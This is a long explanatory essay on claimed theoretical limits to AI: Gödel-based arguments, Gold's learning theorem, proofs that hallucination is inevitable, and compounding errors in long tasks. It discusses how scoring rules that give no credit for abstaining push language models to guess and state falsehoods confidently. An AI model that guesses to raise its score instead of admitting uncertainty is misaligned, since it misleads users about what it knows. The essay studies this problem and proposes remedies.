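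Turing had already considered this argument in 1950. He replied that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has won only a "petty triumph", since another machine could answer it. Lucas thought this missed the point, because he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. He accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect and called the question that defeats them "rather niggling". He even allowed that engineers might one day build a system complex enough to answer Gödel's questions correctly, though he would no longer have called it a machine. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't limit what engineers can build.

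### Consistency, mistakes and revision

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide consensus that the argument fails. The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is to the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G outright, a person has to know that the machine is consistent.

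It may be easy to see whether a simple system is consistent, but nobody can do this for every system. Adding Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to the usual axioms of arithmetic gives a new system. If the conjecture is true, this system is consistent. If it is false, a calculation can verify a counterexample, so the system contradicts itself. Anyone who could always see whether a system is consistent could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, and many others like it, just by looking at the axioms.

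Experts have also been wrong about systems they designed themselves. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church wrote to Gödel suggesting that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had devised. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved the system inconsistent.

Lucas replied that people must assume their own consistency to think at all, and that they can support the assumption with informal arguments. But to use this reply against a particular machine, people would have to know that the machine reasons as they do. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person could be a Turing machine without being able to discover which one. Such a person could not write down the statement G that was supposed to show how they differ from the machine.

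Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, not a policy. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, while people withdraw a claim when shown that it leads to a contradiction. His reply is reasonable, but a machine can also make mistakes and correct them.

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems behind this claim don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes. Human mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques, and Turing thought it only fair to allow machines the same freedom.

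A machine that revises its statements can avoid the conditions of Gödel's theorem. A program can list everything the machine asserts, but the list includes the machine's mistakes and may be inconsistent. The statements the machine never withdraws may be consistent, but in general no program can list them, because the machine might later withdraw any statement it still holds. The theorem in its usual form doesn't cover either set of statements, although Lucas maintained that Gödel's results would still apply to a self-correcting machine.

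Mathematicians need to revise their work too. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the checking exposed errors in it, most of them minor.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* includes an objection, named after C. H. Whiteley, that people have blind spots of the same kind. Everyone else can see that the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This doesn't show that Lucas was less intelligent than everyone else.

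### Penrose's two arguments

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose concluded that mathematicians don't establish truths by following a "knowably sound" procedure, meaning one that people could know never gives a false result. Penrose answered the objection that mathematicians make mistakes by saying that they can correct them, and that only their "unassailable" conclusions count.

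This conclusion is easier to defend than Lucas's, but it implies less about AI. Mathematicians could still be following a sound procedure that is too complicated for anyone to know it is sound. A large neural network is also too complicated for anyone to establish by reading its billions of weights that it will never assert anything false. If people could be machines of that kind, engineers might be able to build one.

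Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, pointed out that most critics of *Shadows of the Mind* had ignored its second argument, which Chalmers found more interesting than the first. The second argument is meant to avoid the problem of inspecting a machine for consistency.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound. If she also supposes that she is F, she can conclude that F is sound. So is a larger system, F′, which consists of F plus the statement that she is F.
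3. She can therefore conclude that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. But F′ can prove everything that she can conclude from the supposition, and by Gödel's theorem it can't prove its own Gödel statement. The supposition must be false.

Chalmers traced the contradiction to the second step, the claim that the mathematician knows that her reasoning is sound. That claim leads to a contradiction even if she isn't a machine. Let S be the sentence "this mathematician will never be certain of S". If she became certain of S, it would be false, and she knows that she is never certain of anything false. She concludes that she will never be certain of S. But that conclusion is S, so she has now become certain of it. The argument therefore gives no reason to reject the supposition that she is a machine.

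The logician Solomon Feferman doubted that formal systems describe mathematicians well. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), he held that mathematicians make progress by trial and error, insight and inspiration, not by searching mechanically through proofs. This is a fair criticism of Penrose's picture of mathematics, but it doesn't distinguish people from computers, which can also work by trial and error.

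Penrose has continued to defend the argument and combines it with a hypothesis in physics. The known laws of physics are mostly computable, so a brain that did something uncomputable would need some other process. Penrose proposed that this process occurs when quantum states collapse in the brain. A forecaster who expects the Gödel argument to limit AI has to accept this hypothesis or something like it, as well as the disputed logic.

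### Gödel's either-or conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the more careful conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the power of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are whole-number equations for which no human reasoning could ever determine whether they have solutions. He called this either-or statement a "mathematically established fact".

Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements that people could ever prove, and that all of these are true. The machine's Gödel statement is then true, but people could never prove it. Its negation is false, so they could never prove that either, and the question would stay unsettled. The only way to avoid such questions is to deny that any machine produces exactly what people could prove.

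In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) sets out a formal framework for provability and truth in which Gödel's either-or statement can be rigorously proved. Results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that it can't be proved in this framework that the mind surpasses every machine. Koellner thinks the framework includes every assumption that Lucas used, or that Penrose used in 1989, and that their arguments therefore can't establish what they claimed.

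Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine because he thought reason would be irrational if it posed questions it could never answer. This was a philosophical argument, and he thought a real proof would first require solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. The sentence S leads to a similar paradox.

This debate is about idealised minds with no limits on time or memory. Human mathematicians will only ever prove a finite number of theorems, and for any finite list of theorems there is a program that prints it. Gödel's theorem therefore can't show that actual people will prove something that no computer could. Whether engineers can build a computer that finds such proofs is a separate question.

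### The claim that finding proofs is inherently hard

In 1929 the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought it "very fortunate" that nobody had mechanical rules for solving every mathematical problem, because with them "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no such rules exist. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) developed this into an argument about AI that doesn't assume people have any special power.

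- **P1.** Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics. Its difficulty is accurately measured by the complexity of a general problem, which is to decide whether any given statement follows from the axioms.
- **P2.** For a wide range of formal systems that mathematicians might use, this general problem has very high complexity.
- **P3.** If a problem has very high complexity, it is inherently difficult to decide arbitrary cases of it with any computer that people can build and use.

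They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

The second premise has strong support. For the usual axioms of mathematics, the general problem is undecidable, because a program that solved it would also solve the halting problem. Weaker systems can be nearly as hard. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every method of deciding statements about whole numbers and addition needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of n symbols, where c is a fixed number and n is large enough. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could need 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits. Rabin presented this result in *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence*.

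Undecidability doesn't prevent a program from finding proofs. A program that tries every possible proof, shortest first, will eventually prove any statement that has a proof. If a statement has no proof, the program may search forever. For provable statements, the obstacle is time, and the time a good method needs varies by statement.

The weak point is therefore P1, the assumption that the hardness of the general problem measures the difficulty of the questions mathematicians actually ask. Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously. Numbers of the form 2^m − 1, they point out, have long had an easier test for being prime than numbers in general, and the questions mathematicians choose might also be easier than arbitrary ones. They wrote that it would be "highly germane" if an automated method had solved a longstanding open question or seemed close to doing so. At the time, they knew of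 no famous open question that a computer deserved credit for solving.

They examined three lesser successes instead:

- In 1996 William McCune's program EQP answered a question from the 1930s about axioms for logic. The successful run took eight days and produced a proof of 13 lines.
- In 2016 a program for satisfiability settled a question about colouring whole numbers with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all match. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof takes up more than 200 terabytes.
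- FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2023, used a language model to write and improve short programs. After about 2.5 million rounds it had found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three evenly spaced in a line. The previous record was 496.

Dean and Naibo classify all three as brute-force search, and argue that one suitable finite object is enough to prove each result. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is equivalent to a claim about every whole number. One counterexample would refute it, but checking numbers one at a time could never prove it. Dean and Naibo therefore expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". They didn't rule out automated methods one day solving a famous problem, but thought this "may still be a long way off".

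There were reasons to doubt this even in 2024. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a finite object that a program can look for and check. Dean and Naibo acknowledged this but thought that finding such proofs would be much harder than anything programs had done. "Brute force" is also a strange description of FunSearch, which tried a few million programs when there were about 10^1975 possible sets of points. Dean and Naibo asked why searching such a tiny fraction was enough but had no answer.

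### What AI proved in 2026

Dean and Naibo named the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem as examples of major open questions. AI systems helped settle both in 2026. A proof by Alpöge and Claude, checked in Lean, settled the Riemann hypothesis in November.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds under the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had found a solution in 88 hours. OpenAI published it on September 8 with a computer-checked proof that infinite speeds can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their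 own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that infinite speeds can occur without an outside force. Terence Tao described the proof, which also has a computer-checkable version, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

On December 2 Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space, other than the single point zero, into itself. The answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, the company's researchers confirmed it, and proof checkers accepted a formal version. The paper is five pages long, so people can read the whole argument, unlike the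 200-terabyte proof about colouring numbers.

These results show that neither Gödel's theorems nor the undecidability of provability prevents machines from finding new and deep proofs. Gödel's theorems apply to Lean because it is a formal system, but the problems that AI solved turned out to have answers that Lean can verify. Premises P2 and P3 are as sound as they were in 2024. P1 is now hard to believe, because famous problems have become much easier to solve while the general problem is exactly as hard as before.

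A Yam News report in late November 2026 listed several Millennium Prize problems as still open, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, which are also among Dean and Naibo's examples. But complexity theory didn't predict which problems would be solved first, or when. Forecasters who expected machines to succeed didn't know when either. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, which was far too optimistic. In 1992 Art Quaife predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would one day be "fair game" for automated reasoning, but gave no date.

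Lucas expected machines to outdo people at most things and claimed only that any given machine must miss some truth that a mind can see, so no list of theorems proved by AI could settle whether he was right. AI's proofs also leave in place the limits that Gödel found. One example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Gödel showed that the axioms of ZFC can't disprove it if they are consistent, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it either. No AI will settle it from those axioms, however capable it becomes. Like human mathematicians, an AI could only propose new axioms and argue for them.

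## Limits on learning language exactly and answering without error

Besides Gödel's theorems about what a formal system can prove, there are limit results about what a learner can work out from examples. Critics have used the results about learning to argue that nothing could learn a language from text alone and, more recently, that language models will always state falsehoods with confidence. In both cases, the theorem uses a standard of success that people and useful machines don't have to meet.

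### What Gold proved about learning from examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem about learning an unknown language, defined as a set of sentences. The learner receives sentences from the language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every sentence in the language eventually appears. Gold called such a sequence a text. The learner never receives corrections or examples of sentences outside the language. After each sentence, it guesses which language the text comes from. If its guess is right from some point on and never changes again, it has identified the language in the limit. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner can do this for every language in the class, whatever text it receives.

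Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) gives a short version of the proof. Take sentences that use only the letter a, such as "a", "aa" and "aaa". Let L₁ contain only "a", L₂ contain "a" and "aa", and so on, and let L∞ contain all of these sentences. A teacher can defeat any learner as follows.

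1. Repeat "a" until the learner guesses L₁. It must do so eventually, because "a" repeated forever is a proper text for L₁.
2. Add "aa", and keep giving sentences from L₂ until the learner guesses L₂.
3. Carry on with L₃, L₄ and so on.

Every sentence eventually appears, so the whole sequence is a proper text for L∞. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often, so it has not identified L∞. A learner that avoids these changes by settling on L∞ early will be wrong if the teacher is using one of the finite languages.

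If the class contains only the finite languages, the learner can succeed by always guessing that the language consists of exactly the sentences it has heard so far. The guess will be right once it has heard them all. The difficulty therefore comes from how the candidate languages overlap, not from the complexity of any one of them. Gold also showed that a learner can identify a very wide range of languages if it has an informant, a source that labels sentences as inside or outside the language.

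### Why the theorem does not rule out learning from text

Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as evidence that children are born with knowledge of grammar. They reasoned that adults seldom tell children which sentences are wrong, so children who could consider any language would face a trap like the one above and could not learn. Since children do learn, the argument goes, something must limit the languages they consider, and because they need this limit from the start, it must be innate.

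Johnson found that critics of this argument had often misread the theorem. Terrence Deacon attributed the result to the complexity of grammar, although the proof works for languages as simple as strings of a's. Others objected that Gold had assumed a learner with no biases, but the theorem covers every learner, because the teacher can adapt the text to whatever the learner does.

Johnson finds the argument flawed because "learnable" changes meaning partway through. Nearly every child in a normal home learns the local language, or something close to it, within a few years, after hearing perhaps four million sentences. Gold's learner has no deadline, but it has to find exactly the right language from every possible text, including texts designed to mislead it. Nobody has shown that children could do that. Johnson compares applying Gold's theorem to children with applying Gödel's theorem to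 calculators. No calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, but the truths it misses never come up in normal use.

The argument would apply to machines as well. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model is trained on text people have written, without a list of the sentences they would reject. If learning a language from such data were impossible without an innate grammar, language models could not write grammatical English, since nobody builds a grammar into them. They can, so the broad reading of Gold's theorem is wrong, though children may still rely on an innate grammar.

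Learning is easier in practice partly because ordinary text doesn't come from a hostile teacher. Gold remarked that if a learner guesses too large a language, "the sample will never tell you you're wrong" (quoted in *Identification of Probabilities*, 2017). This is true if the teacher can hold back sentences indefinitely, but not if sentences turn up at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose that in L∞ a string of n letters has probability 1/2ⁿ. A learner who hears 100 strings, none longer than three letters, can be fairly sure that the language is not L∞, because L∞ would produce such a sample only about once in 630,000 tries.

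Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, used this idea soon after Gold's theorem appeared. Horning's procedure gives each candidate grammar a starting probability and updates it as sentences arrive. It can't prove that any grammar is correct, and Horning accepted that all such methods will sometimes infer a wrong one. Horning wanted the chance of settling on the right grammar to eventually become as high as one likes. Later work extended the approach well beyond the grammars Horning studied. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) describes a theorem that a learner can identify any computable source of sentences, including how often it produces each sentence, from positive examples alone. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) points out that an idealised learner can treat every possible computation as a hypothesis, so it needs no innate limit on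 grammars. These results assume unlimited data and computing time, so they remove a logical obstacle without showing how much text a real learner needs.

### Producing sentences without knowing the language

Gold's learner had to name the hidden language, which nobody asks a language model to do. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's hostile teacher but changed the task. After each example, the learner has to output a new sentence from the hidden language, and it succeeds if all its outputs are correct from some point on. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. The learner can check whether a sentence belongs to any given language on the list, but it isn't told which one is hidden.

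A small example with numbers in place of sentences shows how the algorithm works. Let the list be:

- L₁: all whole numbers from 1 up;
- L₂: the even numbers, plus 1;
- L₃: the even numbers, plus 1 and 3;
- L₄: the even numbers, plus 1, 3 and 5; and so on.

No learner can identify every language on this list, because the languages from L₂ onwards keep growing towards L₁, which creates the kind of problem Gold described.

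The obvious strategy, using the first language on the list that fits the examples, fails here because L₁ always fits. If the hidden language is L₃, a learner that has seen 1, 2, 3 and 4 will offer 5 as its next number. The teacher will never show a 5 but also never says that 5 is wrong, so the learner repeats the mistake forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is more cautious. At step t it looks at the first t languages and keeps the ones that contain every example so far. It calls a language critical if it lies entirely inside every earlier language that it has kept. It then takes the last critical language and outputs the smallest number in it that the teacher hasn't shown. If the teacher counts upwards from 1, the first six steps are:

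| Examples so far | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L₁ | 2 |
| 1, 2 | L₂ | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | L₃ | 4 |
| 1 to 4 | L₃ | 6 |
| 1 to 5 | L₄ | 6 |
| 1 to 6 | L₄ | 8 |

If the hidden language is L₁, the learner never settles on it, but every output is correct. If the hidden language is L₃, the teacher can't show a 5, so the learner stays with L₃ and is also correct.

The same reasoning works for any list. If an earlier language lacks some sentence of the hidden one, the learner rules it out as soon as the teacher shows that sentence. Once the learner has ruled out all such languages, the hidden language is critical. Any critical language further down the list must contain only sentences from the hidden language, so whatever the learner outputs is correct.

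The learner can't tell when it has reached this stage, and for an infinite list the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes. Language models also work differently, relying heavily on how often words occur together, so the theorem doesn't explain their success or predict how well they will do. It does show that Gold's result depended on requiring the learner to name the language, because the same hostile teacher can't prevent the learner from producing correct sentences.

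The table also shows that caution reduces the learner's breadth. When the hidden language contains every number, the learner still outputs only even ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow part of the range it should cover. They asked whether any method has to give up some breadth to be sure of producing only valid sentences. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that later work settled this question for a large family of language models. The main paper on it, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), describes a trade-off between hallucination and mode collapse. The trade-off arises because, as Gold showed, no learner can identify every language on a list like the one above. If a learner could produce every unseen sentence of the hidden language and nothing else, its range of outputs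 would reveal which language it was.

This trade-off is a better guide to real models than Gold's theorem, because people want models that are both accurate and wide-ranging. But it still assumes a learner that sees only valid examples. Developers also train models on judgements of which answers are bad, the kind of information that Gold's informant provides.

### The claim that every model must hallucinate

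A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that no design or training method can eliminate hallucination. They represent the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct answer to each question. They define a model as any program that always produces an answer, and they count it as hallucinating if it gets even one question wrong. They then number the models and the questions and use the diagonal method that Turing used to choose f so that its answer to each question differs from that of the model with the same number. They also construct a version of f that differs from the first model on every question, from the second on every question after the first, and so on, so each model is wrong infinitely often.

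The proof is correct, but the conclusion about real models needs another premise. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so hallucination must be inevitable in the real world too, but that doesn't follow. They built f from the models' own answers in order to contradict them, not from facts about history or medicine. Since f is computable, some other program can answer every question correctly by computing it. The theorem shows that no model can be right about every possible version of the truth, but a real model has to deal with only one. Their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because only one output is correct for each question.

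No general method exists for answering some questions, such as whether an arbitrary program halts. A model can still avoid answering them falsely by responding "I don't know". Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give the example of the continuum hypothesis, for which an acceptable answer is that the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove it.

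Results of this kind soon reached the general public. Scientific American published Lauren Leffer's article "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating" in 2024. In January 2025, Nature ran an article by Nicola Jones under the headline that hallucinations "can't be stopped" but that some techniques can limit the damage. Suzuki and colleagues cite Jones's article and a Wikipedia entry as examples of how people had come to treat the diagonal theorems as a fundamental limit on language models.

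An infinite number of errors can still be very rare. Suppose the probability that a question has n characters is 1/2ⁿ. Infinitely many possible questions are longer than 30 characters, but together they make up only about one in a billion questions asked. Suzuki and colleagues proved that, whatever the correct answers are and however often each question comes up, enough correct training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes. The diagonal theorem still guarantees infinitely many errors, but users would then almost never encounter them.

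The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. Nobody would build this program, because the proof needs enough data to cover all the short questions that might come up, and an alphabet of 27 characters allows more than 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. They show that this much data is unavoidable if one assumes nothing about the truth, for the same reason that no learner beats chance on average over all possible problems. So neither this theorem nor the one it answers is a forecast. The theorem does support their narrower conclusion that frequent hallucination in a real model is caused by its data or its algorithm and isn't explained by the diagonal argument.

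### Why models that imitate text make things up

A different theorem does explain some errors that users see. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can't work out such a fact from a general rule, so it has to learn it from the training data.

Suppose that 20% of new posts about lunch report facts that are not in the training data. A model that imitates such posts accurately will also devote about 20% of its output to lunches that are not in its training data. The data doesn't show which of these lunches happened, and far more false lunch stories are possible than true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. Kalai and Vempala call such a model calibrated, meaning that if statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, the model produces each group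 about as often as people do.

The fraction of training posts whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of how often the next post will contain a new fact. This method goes back to Turing. It works because, if a random post is removed from the training data, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under some assumptions about the facts and with at least 99% probability, a model's hallucination rate is at least this fraction minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small.

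The bound varies greatly with the kind of fact. If half of all lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of its lunch reports. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem does not explain why models have often invented them. It also does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala warned in their introduction that the result should "not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

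Their definition of truth is also limited. In this framework, a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents could produce it (*Innovation*, 2026). A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to errors of every kind by comparing writing with a simpler task. Divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In the simpler task, half the items are valid examples from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and a classifier has to tell which are which. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts an item as valid if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then

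err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the fraction of the model's outputs that are errors, and err_c is the fraction of items that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often text above the threshold appears in the model's outputs and how often it appears in the training text.

1. The classifier can accept an error or reject a valid item. Each group makes up half the test, so 2 × err_c is the fraction of errors it accepts plus the fraction of valid text it rejects.
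2. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts 10% of all errors, the model therefore produces those errors more than 10% of the time.
3. If it rejects 10% of the valid text and δ is zero, 10% of the model's own output also falls at or below the threshold. Valid items can make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest consists of errors.
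4. Adding the two amounts, and allowing for δ, gives the bound.

A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and only two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a per cent. For birthdays the model has never seen, the classifier can do no better than chance. If the model always names a date and δ is near zero, the lower bound on its error rate is then close to 100%.

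Some errors come from a model's limited ability rather than from missing information. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word in its chain of thought and found the single D. The bound applies to both models, but the better one makes fewer classification errors of this sort, so its minimum error rate is lower. Forecasters can expect progress to remove many of these errors. Better reasoning won't let a model work out a stranger's birthday, though the model might be able to look it up.

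### Abstaining and guessing

The bound allows fewer errors as δ grows. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful model, which answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". They cite Jones, Leffer, and Xu and colleagues, among others, as arguing that hallucinations are inevitable, and reply that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained.

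Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to all the outputs above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up together would improve its predictions, so training usually corrects the imbalance. Later training has other goals and can move a model away from this kind of calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Calibration in the theorem means matching the training text, so a model that abstains whenever it isn't sure may violate the theorem's condition and still judge its own knowledge very well.

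Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

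One of the nine is Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic disciplines. If a model scores 75% on it, a forecaster can't infer a hallucination rate from the score, because it doesn't show how many of the remaining questions the model answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 75%, the penalty is three points, so a model that is right three times out of four breaks even. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above the target. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as two points, which doesn't match its own formula.) Models with search tools still need such a rule, since a search can fail and leave the model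 to guess or abstain.

The software-checking competition that Sultan and colleagues used to test models on the halting problem already has a rule like this. It penalizes a wrong "terminates" so heavily that the answer is worth giving only with more than about 94% confidence. Sultan and colleagues recorded an abstention ("unknown") whenever a model gave conflicting answers about the same program. The same check would have replaced DeepSeek-V3's answers with "unknown" when it gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, even though the question asked for an answer only if it knew.

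## Limits from accumulating errors and recycled data

The theorems about hallucination mostly concern single answers. An AI system that works for hours has many more chances to make a mistake, and a model trained on the output of earlier models can inherit their mistakes. According to two well-known arguments, these mistakes must build up until progress stops.

### Why small errors look fatal

In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun argued that language models could not become reliable without a major redesign, because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that all n tokens are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. People also apply this formula to the steps of a long task. If e is 1%, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps almost never does.

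The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that e is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the system never recovers from one. Even if all three assumptions are true, the formula sets no maximum length. A system succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/e steps, so halving e doubles that length. To conclude that long tasks will stay out of reach, one also has to assume that e will stop falling.

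Independent errors are also easy to reduce. The system can make three tries at each step and take the majority answer. A step then goes wrong only if at least two tries do, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.03%. The chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 97%, with three times as much computation. John von Neumann used majority votes in the 1950s to show that people could build reliable computers from unreliable parts. Voting fails if the system makes the same mistake every time, but then the errors aren't independent and the original formula doesn't apply either.

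Correcting errors changes the result even more. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 10% chance per step of noticing and fixing the mistake. In the long run it is on course about 91% of the time, however long the task is. Romero describes an example, the 17-million-line computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude. At one error per million lines, the chance of writing the whole proof correctly in a single attempt would be about one in 24 million, but the proof checker finds the errors so the writer can fix them.

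### Apple's puzzle study

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), whose results many people took as proof of a basic limit. They tested language models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

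The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On the smallest puzzles the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest ones both kinds of model scored zero. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models started writing less reasoning, although they had tokens left.

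Critics replied within days. Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the study failed to distinguish a model's ability to reason from its ability to write out a long answer. Models sometimes stopped because the full list of moves would be too long, and the automatic scoring counted this as failure. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles also had no solution.

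The point about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The point about length is weaker because the models failed at ten disks, even though listing the required 1,023 moves would take roughly 10,000 of the 64,000 tokens they could use.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another explanation. It tested a version of the puzzle that used ten disks with random labels instead of the usual order of sizes, so that models couldn't rely on memorised solutions. The prompt gave an exact rule for every move, and the model had to write out the first c moves. As c grew, accuracy fell in a way that fitted a build-up of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning.

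That is close to LeCun's picture, but no single error rate fits all of Apple's results. One model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about five in a river-crossing puzzle. The number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty when some steps are much harder than others.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) chose the Tower of Hanoi for *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* because models had failed on it beyond five or six disks. Their system solved it with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length.

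The model had a lot of outside help. A separate program ran the whole process:

1. It called the model afresh for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the position that would result.
2. It discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were more often wrong.
3. It collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next call.

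Suppose each reply is right with probability p. In the worst case, where all wrong replies agree, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), where k is the lead required to win. The table applies this formula to a model with a 1% error rate.

| Required lead | Chance of an error per move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
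| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step. The actual model made an error in roughly one reply in a thousand, and a lead of three was enough.

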